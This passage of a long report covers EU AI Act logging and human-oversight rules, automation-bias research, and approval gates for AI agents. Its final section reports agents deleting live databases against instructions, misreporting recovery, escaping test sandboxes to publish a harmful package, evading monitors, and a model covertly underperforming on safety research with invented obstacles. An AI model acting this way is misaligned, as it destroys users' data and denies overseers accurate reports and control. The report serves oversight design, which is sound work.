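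Each of these additions makes the log more intrusive. But the GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, and its storage limitation principle limits how long an organisation may keep it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) ties the retention and deletion of logs to both principles. The hiring log would contain data about the recruiter as well as the 200 applicants.

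The company in *Engaged AI Governance* logged the customer organisation but not the individual who oversaw the AI's output. Fixing this would have meant changing its login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with privacy. The Act explicitly requires logs to identify such individuals only for remote biometric identification. Providers of other systems need their own reason to log names, such as proving that a qualified person reviewed a decision.

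Recording everything would not solve the problem. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows an AI agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient. Storing more of the same data would add private messages and passwords without supplying the missing fact. The paper recommends limiting what people may use logs for, giving access by role, setting retention rules and providing a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

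A hiring tool could, for example, log a code for each applicant and a reference to the CV instead of a second copy. A leaked log would then expose less personal data, but the employer must delete the CVs and log entries at the same time. If it deletes CVs after three months and log entries after twelve, each entry will refer to a missing CV for its last nine months, and nobody will be able to judge the applicant's score. AESIA recommends that organisations authorise and document every deletion, and says they cannot delete records involved in legal proceedings until someone authorises it. It also recommends recording who opened the logs, when, from where and with what permission.

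Checks for discrimination create the most difficult conflict between logging and privacy. In AESIA's example, a system for promoting employees raises an alert if it frequently favours one gender or ethnicity. But AESIA suggests logging only employees' education, experience and skills, and the alerts require data on gender and ethnicity. Adding gender and ethnicity to every entry would expose some of the most sensitive information about employees to everyone who can read the log.

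The employer could instead run the check on separate, more closely guarded data and log only the result, for instance that 40 of 400 men and 12 of 300 women received promotions. An auditor would see rates of 10 and 4 percent and could ask for an explanation without learning anyone's gender from the log. In a department of six people, such a summary could identify individuals, so the employer would have to combine departments or report over a longer period.

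## Human oversight under the EU AI Act and its draft standard

A log can show that a recruiter rejected 180 applicants without opening their applications, but it can't make the recruiter open them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses oversight itself by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's deadlines seems to have left this article unchanged, since the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no amendments to it.

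### What an overseer must be able to do

Human oversight under Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

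The provider must supply the system in a form that lets its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

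These are all abilities, and the list doesn't require a person to use them on a given day or to approve each output. If a recruiter could override a hiring tool's ranking but never does, the provider may still have complied. The deployer has separate duties under Article 26. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

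The wording on automation bias is weak, because a person can know about a bias and still have it. Designers can do more than warn users. For example, a hiring tool can withhold its score so that the recruiter cannot copy it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* asks providers whether their system can withhold an answer when its confidence is low or an applicant differs from the people it was designed for, and whether it shows several alternatives instead of a single prediction.

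Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces the part of the Act's preamble that explains Article 14. The recital says that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override. The payment service's $5,000 cap on the refund agent is such a constraint, but the retailer's written policy is not.

Before proposing the Act, the European Commission considered a wider range of oversight measures, which *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces to a 2020 White Paper. The White Paper listed human approval before an output takes effect, human review afterwards, monitoring with the power to intervene or switch off the system, and design limits that make the system hand the decision to a person. Article 14 lets the provider choose among these measures, except for one kind of system.

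### Two people for a biometric match

Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a remote biometric match before the deployer acts on it. This two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

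How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers work "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the pair still confirms one in ten. Even reviewers who work apart will probably fall somewhere between these rates, because they look at the same blurred photograph and the same lookalike.

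Recital 73 makes the two-person verification rule fairly easy to satisfy. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatically logging each verification can be enough. However, an operator who has just seen the system report a match is unlikely to judge it independently.

### The draft standard on oversight

CEN's draft standard for Article 14, prEN 18229-3, is newer than its logging draft. In February 2026, VDE still expected one standard to cover logging, transparency and oversight. By 11 March, CEN had a separate project called "Transparency and human oversight". The draft that the German standards body DIN published on 7 August covers only oversight. The public enquiry in Germany closed on 7 October. According to CEN's scope statement, the draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put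 them into service.

Only the contents list of CEN's draft is openly available; DIN sells the draft itself from 105.20 euros. The list gives the topics but not the requirements. Its order suggests a method in which the provider identifies risk scenarios, considers the "reaction timeframe", and then selects and documents the oversight measures. Other headings cover cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, "overload and conflict", and the review of oversight assignments.

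The draft groups the measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for approving every output in advance, although some form of this may appear under another heading. Biometric identification is again the exception, because a clause on the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" seems to require this approval. Another clause covers the reviewers' independence, which could make up for the recital's loose wording.

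The draft also has a clause for each of four ways to intervene. AESIA's oversight guide uses an invented system that proposes aid payments to families, and the four would work roughly like this if it proposed 300 euros a month for a family entitled to 450:

| Function | What the official does |
|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignores the proposal and works out the amount from the family's file |
| Override | Replaces 300 with 450 before the payment goes out |
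| Reverse | Discovers the error after payment and sends the missing 150 euros |
| Safe state | Stops the system from making proposals and passes new applications to staff |

Not every system can offer all four. An official can correct a payment, but a doctor cannot remove insulin from a patient and can only treat its effects. When an output is irreversible, the provider has to rely on measures that work before the output takes effect.

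ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document on human oversight, is also in draft. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft international standard from November 2025, with a public enquiry that ended on 16 February 2026. Like CEN's oversight draft, ISO/IEC 42105 does not yet provide a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Spain's stricter advice

Until the standards are ready, companies can use another guide from AESIA (2025), on Article 14. The agency last revised it on 10 December 2025, and it is not legally binding. Besides a human in the loop, the guide describes two levels of involvement. A human on the loop can reverse an action after the system has taken it. A human in command has ultimate responsibility for the system and makes the critical decisions about it, whichever of the other levels applies.

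*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "human on the loop" differently, to mean a person who monitors the system and intervenes on exceptions, possibly while it is running. A contract that promises a "human on the loop" should therefore specify when that person acts.

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when there are many decisions, and advises against relying on reversing decisions later because some harms are hard to undo. This goes well beyond the text of Article 14. Its guide also recommends recording both the system's proposed action and the person's final choice, which would at least make overrides visible.

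Its example for a human in the loop is an insulin pump. The system proposes the next dose, a doctor validates or adjusts it, and the patient fills the pump with the approved amount. This can work when a doctor sets a dose at most once a day. No doctor could realistically approve a correction every half hour through the night, and most patients with such a pump would be asleep.

### How the time available determines the measure

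The contents list of prEN 18229-3 does not define "reaction timeframe", but it most naturally means the time between the first sign of a problem and the harm. This can be too short for anyone to react. In 2018, a self-driving car in the United States alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, according to The Parliament Magazine. A car at 60 km/h travels just over three metres in 0.2 seconds. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the driver's attention to drift.

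The insulin pump from the logging example leaves more time, though less than it seems. The patient's true glucose was 75 milligrams per decilitre, but the faulty sensor led the pump to give 1.5 units at 02:10, 02:40 and 03:10. This example assumes that each dose lowers glucose by 60 milligrams per decilitre, evenly over four hours, and that the body does not compensate. Glucose would then fall below 54, which doctors consider seriously low, at about 03:07, roughly three minutes before the 03:10 alert about frequent doses.

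If the pump had alerted the patient at 02:40, when the reading had not moved after the first dose, the patient would have had 27 minutes to wake up and do a finger-prick test. If it had also withheld the second dose while waiting for an answer, that time would have doubled. A system's default action when nobody responds can therefore lengthen the reaction timeframe as well as determine what happens when it ends.

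Such an early alert would often be a false alarm, because insulin takes a while to act and an unchanged reading after half an hour is often harmless. A patient woken by false alarms most nights will learn to silence the alert. A built-in limit avoids this. If the pump needed confirmation to give more than two units within an hour, it would have blocked the 02:40 dose even with nobody awake. On a night when the sensor was right, the limit would leave the patient with high glucose for some hours, but that usually does less harm than a severe low.

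Family aid is slower. Suppose an office pays at the end of each month and an official needs 12 minutes to check a proposal. With 600 applications a month, the work takes 120 hours, and one official can check every proposal before payment. If a recession raises the number to 6,000, the office needs 1,200 hours, or about eight officials. The deadline is the same, but one official can no longer check every proposal before it. CEN's heading on overload may cover this sort of problem.

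| Measure | Insulin pump at night | Family aid |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the output takes effect | Impossible while the patient sleeps | Possible with enough officials |
| Continuous monitoring | Possible in intensive care but not at home | Of little use, because nothing changes from minute to minute |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Works if the alert comes early and the pump withholds insulin meanwhile | Useful for odd cases, such as a large drop in a family's payment |
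| Retrospective review | Too late for the patient, but may reveal a faulty batch of sensors | Can correct the amount, though a family may have gone weeks without money |

The office might respond by reviewing a sample after payment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its self-assessment list for them, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), gives 10 percent as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, one official could again do the work, because she would review 600 of the 6,000 proposals. If 4 percent of the proposals are wrong, she will find about 24 errors, and about 216 families will keep the wrong amount. Her sample gives a good estimate of the error rate, which the office can use to decide whether to run the system at all.

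With alerts, the system determines what the overseer sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. The argument rests partly on a small experiment on routing outputs to reviewers, which covered one model and one task and did not observe any reviewers' decisions. The pump case still makes the point plausible, because the pump's software treated the false reading as correct and so had no basis for raising an alert until the doses became frequent.

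### Whether overseers catch errors

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for an experiment on human oversight and discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked somebody who had done well.

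The researchers divided the professionals into three groups of similar size. One group decided without AI. Another got recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. The third used a "fair" AI that left out both characteristics. Participants knew which AI they had. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade.

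The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. Their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country and could override a fair recommendation as easily as an unfair one.

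The result casts doubt on the "remain aware" wording of Article 14, because these overseers had both a warning and an explanation. It is weaker evidence of blind trust, since choosing between two applicants at random would match the AI half the time, and 55 percent is not far above that. The participants may also have had a financial reason to follow the biased system. In the researchers' checks, the generic lending model was right 91.7 percent of the time and the fair one 84.5 percent, with a similar gap for hiring. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Overseers are unlikely to protect applicants' rights if their employer rewards only good predictions.

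The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which reports on this kind of annotation task, found that people sceptical of AI were more accurate overall, although they sometimes changed labels that were right. Showing people three errors at the start made little difference to their later behaviour.

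To counter automation bias, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs during testing and training. This can reveal who misses errors, but the experiment's last finding gives some reason to doubt that seeing a few errors will change anyone's habits. The participants, however, got no training or feedback of the kind an employer could provide.

Automation bias is probably weaker among skilled staff than in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all tested experts on work that matched their jobs. Other studies of such experts did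 find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker. The Joint Research Centre's experiment falls in between, because its participants were professionals but do not normally hire people based on how fast they do arithmetic.

Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the US Military Academy and the general public, and found that people switched to incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of cases in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. The experiment could not measure how often people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and alert-triggered oversight is most exposed to that error.

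Undue trust in AI recommendations does harm even when it is rare, if it occurs where the recommendations are badly wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Sele and Chugunova found human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Counting only overrides would miss this, since monitors might correct small errors and approve large ones.

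### When oversight helps

Human oversight can make a system's predictions less accurate. The review *Man and machine* (2026) summarises an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people with an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone.

*Man and machine* also reports a 2025 study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. When researchers gave a prediction model additional information, it became better at predicting these judges' decisions and worse at predicting those of the underperformers. This suggests that the better judges were using facts the algorithm did not have, and using them well, while the others may have been reacting to noise.

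It also suggests giving overseers information from outside the system. A patient can use a finger-prick test to discover that the pump's sensor is wrong, which the pump's own display would not reveal. An official who can telephone a family may learn that a parent lost a job last week. A reviewer who has only the inputs the system has already processed, and less time to examine them, will rarely have grounds to disagree with it.

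Accuracy is also an incomplete measure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that one must know the correct outcome to say whether a machine misled an overseer, and that Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as errors. In hiring, a provider and an employer may define fairness differently. If the tool meets the provider's definition and a recruiter overrides it to satisfy the employer's, the log will show the disagreement but not whether the tool or the recruiter was right.

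### Who takes the blame

The best-known criticism of oversight rules comes from Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment with Chen. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight the rules require, and that the rules still make poor systems look acceptable. Blame for errors then shifts from the organisation that chose the system to the employee who signed off its output. Before a public agency deploys an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

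The refund agent shows how this could happen. Suppose a supervisor, M. Okafor, gets 300 requests in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 96 seconds for each. The agent is wrong in 15 of them, and she catches ten. The log now shows that she approved five wrong refunds, and no entry attributes an error to the agent, although all 15 would have gone through without her. The retailer could discipline her for the five without changing the agent or her workload.

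Some official guidance makes it easier to blame the overseer. AESIA's guide says, in its comments on automation bias, that final responsibility for a prediction or decision inherently rests with the people who interact with the system. Elsewhere the same guide assigns responsibility to those in charge at the provider and the organisation using the system, which is closer to the Act's approach of placing duties on providers and deployers. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. A provider therefore has an incentive to write instructions so demanding that every accident involves a breach of them.

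Defenders of oversight rules reply that oversight was never meant to be the only safeguard. Article 14 refers in particular to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include risk management and accuracy. The EDPS states in its checklist that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has design deficiencies and should not go into production until they are fixed. By that test, the retailer would have to improve an agent that gets one in 20 of these refunds wrong before asking a supervisor to catch its errors.

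The checklist also includes root-cause analysis instead of scapegoating after a failure, a maximum workload per shift, and authority for operators to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. These measures would address much of Green's criticism if organisations adopted them. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment tool, and the EDPS says it is not meant for formal compliance checks. CEN's draft may go further, because its part on measures carried out by the deployer has a clause headed "Limitations on residual risk", which could stop a provider from leaving a serious danger for the deployer's staff to manage.

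Another reply is to spread oversight across several roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an AI system that transcribes and evaluates job interviews, where the transcription makes more errors for certain applicants. A recruiter who suspects a bad transcript can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess that applicant independently. But she sees one applicant at a time, so she may never notice that certain applicants get worse transcripts. A second group watches results across all interviews. Both this group and a compliance group can stop the evaluation module, and the compliance group can also propose a fix.

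This arrangement matches responsibility to power better than a single signature does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. M. Okafor could influence each refund, but she had no say over the agent's error rate, the 300 requests or the time she had to read them. If people are to use the log to assign blame fairly, it also needs to record those facts and the name of the manager who set them.

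## AI agents that acted without approval: Replit in 2025 and the security tests of 2026

A supervisor like M. Okafor can refuse a refund because the request reaches her before the money leaves. AI agents that write software often run commands themselves, so a person may learn of an action only from its effects. In July 2025, one such agent deleted a company's live database after its user ordered a freeze on changes.

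### The Replit deletion

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs apps from a user's written requests. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build a web app around a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code after nine days of working with it. When he returned to the project, the database was gone.

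Besides ordering the freeze, he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

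The agent then falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, and he accused it of fabricating reports and user data to cover up the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that returns an app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. Replit did recover the data. A user who believes recovery is impossible may start rebuilding by hand, or give up while a good copy still exists. The list of stored checkpoints would have been a better source than the agent, which generates statements about its own actions the same way it generates any other text.

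Geeks Around Globe reports that Replit's chief executive apologised and that the company introduced database separation and safer rollback. Separation lets an agent work on a test database without access to the live one. This limits the damage when an agent disobeys a freeze, but doesn't make the agent more likely to obey one.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Separation did not protect PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds with a single request to its hosting company, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company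 database in nine seconds*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask for help, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026). It used an access token it had found, which the company had not realised also worked on the live system. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that Railway did not ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

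When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the written safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises some caution about the details because part of the account comes from the chatbot. The list shows that the agent had access to the rules when it answered, but it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. Railway's record of the request, with the time and the token, would be more reliable. PocketOS also eventually recovered its data.

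### Why an instruction is not an approval gate

Lemkin's freeze was text in the agent's conversation, so it worked only if the agent obeyed it. An approval gate has to operate outside the agent, in the service that carries out the action. Replit could have made the live database reject every deletion until Lemkin lifted the freeze himself. Railway could have asked the account owner to confirm on a phone. If the agent could give that confirmation on the owner's behalf, no person would have to approve the action.

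Nobody could approve every command an agent runs, so human approval is best reserved for actions that are hard to undo or that weaken other protections. Two of the examples below come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes actions an automated check blocked inside the company.

| Action | Example | Possible gate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent deletes PocketOS's database and backups | The hosting company waits for the account owner's confirmation |
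| Payment | The refund agent sends 5,000 dollars to a new bank account | The payment service rejects refunds above 1,000 dollars without a supervisor's approval |
| Publication | After an upload to an internal drive fails, Claude tries to put the report on a public code-sharing site | The network blocks uploads to public sites until a person approves the file and the destination |
| Change of permissions | Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chooses a role with full administrative control | Only a human administrator can grant the role |

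A change of permissions needs human approval, even though an administrator can usually reverse it in a minute, because an agent with full control might remove the other approval requirements or switch off the log.

A delay can sometimes replace human approval for deletions. If a hosting company keeps deleted volumes for a week, the owner can restore them, and nobody has to review the request beforehand. Keeping the volumes takes up storage and conflicts with a customer's legal right to have personal data erased promptly. The delay also gives no protection if the agent can delete the retained copy.

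An approval must also identify the action it covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when the automated check let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but counted vague consent as approval. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A log entry that reads "approved by user" is also too vague. The entry should include the exact command and its target, so that nobody can later claim the approval covered something else.

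### Real systems in the security tests

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems. The tests use invented targets, usually in an environment with no internet connection. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of such an environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by a partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

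| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July takes place |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing 141,006 test runs and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
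| 30 July | It publishes its findings |
| August | It discovers that its search had missed a set of transcripts, and finds the January incident in them |

The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything, and neither had Anthropic, although its transcripts, the full records of each run, contained the evidence from the start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. As with Knight Capital's 97 emails, the records existed but nobody was responsible for acting on them in time.

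The January incident stayed hidden longest because Anthropic's initial search did not include its transcripts. Anthropic found them while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

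That conclusion depends on one company's records and on one of its models' interpretation of them. Anthropic has notified all the affected parties and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR can check how Anthropic interpreted the transcripts. Some of the draft formats for agents address independent recording, which would also let an investigator check whether the transcripts are complete.

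Meta and Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

### What the transcripts established

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour, long before Anthropic knew it existed.

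According to the transcript, which numbers each action, the model reached the real internet at action 30 and had decided to publish the package by action 69. At action 82 it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack and "not okay", then concluded that its surroundings were probably simulated. It published the package at around action 1,395.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim and conceded that it had relied too much on what the model wrote about itself. Its researchers had shown the results of the model's commands, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly reached that conclusion for about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also edited the transcript and reran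 the model from chosen points. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not noticeably change what it did. The model abandoned its original route to publication only when a message stated outright that a system was live on the public internet.

A conventional audit log, recording each action with its time and outcome, would have been enough to show the sequence of events. The reruns required a record of everything the model had read up to that point. Even with this evidence, Anthropic does not claim to know what the model believed, and it considers its attempts to read the model's internal state inconclusive.

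### What a live alert could have caught

An alert at action 30 would have come 1,365 actions before publication. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Even if this one took only 10 hours, a person would have had more than seven hours to stop it, assuming the actions were evenly spaced. The test was supposed to have no outside connections, so any connection was a fault and could have triggered the alert without a judgment about the model's intentions.

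Anthropic also checked whether safeguards it uses elsewhere would have caught the three main incidents. These were auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code that checks actions before they run, and a separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Model | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked | Result of the later review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed, with about 1% of actions flagged |
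| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught, with about half of the actions during the attack flagged |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model described the harm |

The later review probably would have missed the worst incident because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions. With the internal research model, however, the reasoning revealed the harm. It therefore makes sense to review a transcript twice, with and without the agent's explanations.

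Since the incidents, Anthropic has added a live monitor for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because in reruns Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block.

The tests also gave the model no way to hand back a task it could not finish. The internal research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model could no longer complete the exercise and looked elsewhere. It eventually recognised that it was dealing with a real company and stopped. When researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. They then added an instruction that let the model end a broken task, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. With that instruction, it ended the task every time within four turns of discovering that the target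 was gone. Such an exit takes almost no effort to add, but it works only if the agent recognises that it is stuck.

In another rerun, researchers told Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when this instruction was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when the instruction came three turns earlier. These figures come from one model in an unusual test, so they don't explain the Replit deletion, but they are a good reason not to rely on a freeze announced earlier in a long conversation.

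Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false. Testers should also confirm that each exercise is solvable and run a live monitor that has been given the exercise's limits.

### How often people approve

Approval gates work only if the people approving requests read them. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic found that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval. Some of these rules covered every command, and many more covered programming languages such as Python, which is nearly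 as broad because a Python script can do almost anything.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The low override rate at Cigna was inconclusive for the same reason. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with approval fatigue.

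The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval. But low stakes cannot easily explain why the testers became less careful during a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This may be because a plan describes the work in terms a developer can judge, or because plans are more often wrong. Either way, rejecting a bad plan prevents all the commands that would have followed from it.

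Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that goes wrong slowly, but it would not have protected PocketOS, which lost its data in nine seconds.

### What replaced approval of each action

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A second AI model, called a classifier, now decides whether to allow many actions that users previously approved. According to the company's description of the original design, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. The classifier checks all other actions, including system commands and requests to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the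 agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user. If the agent cannot ask anyone, the session ends. Auto mode therefore has rules for when to escalate and what to do when no one is available to answer, both of which Lemkin's code freeze lacked.

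The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 percent. The human testers caught only six that it missed, and 110 got past both. Having a tired person review every command after the classifier did would therefore have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

If an agent took 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, a person who had to approve every action would stop one or two of the dangerous ones, at the rate in Anthropic's test. The classifier would stop about nine. It would also block about four harmless actions if it performed as it did on 10,000 real commands in an earlier test. A person who had to review only the 13 blocked actions could give each one proper attention.

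The classifier has weaknesses that these averages don't show. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

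Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include the PocketOS deletion. A classifier also cannot satisfy a law such as California's SB 1120, which requires a health professional to make the decision. If a company relies on a classifier, the log should include the classifier's version, decision and reason, because there is no human reviewer to question afterwards.

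Checking one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many steps, such as sixty small refunds to one card. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, the company began monitoring whole runs and gave users more visibility and control.

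### When the log shows nothing wrong

Gates and monitors check for actions that should not have happened and can easily miss work that an agent leaves out. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the researchers. The model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less.

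IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August, after its researchers complained that their work was going badly. One project had made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

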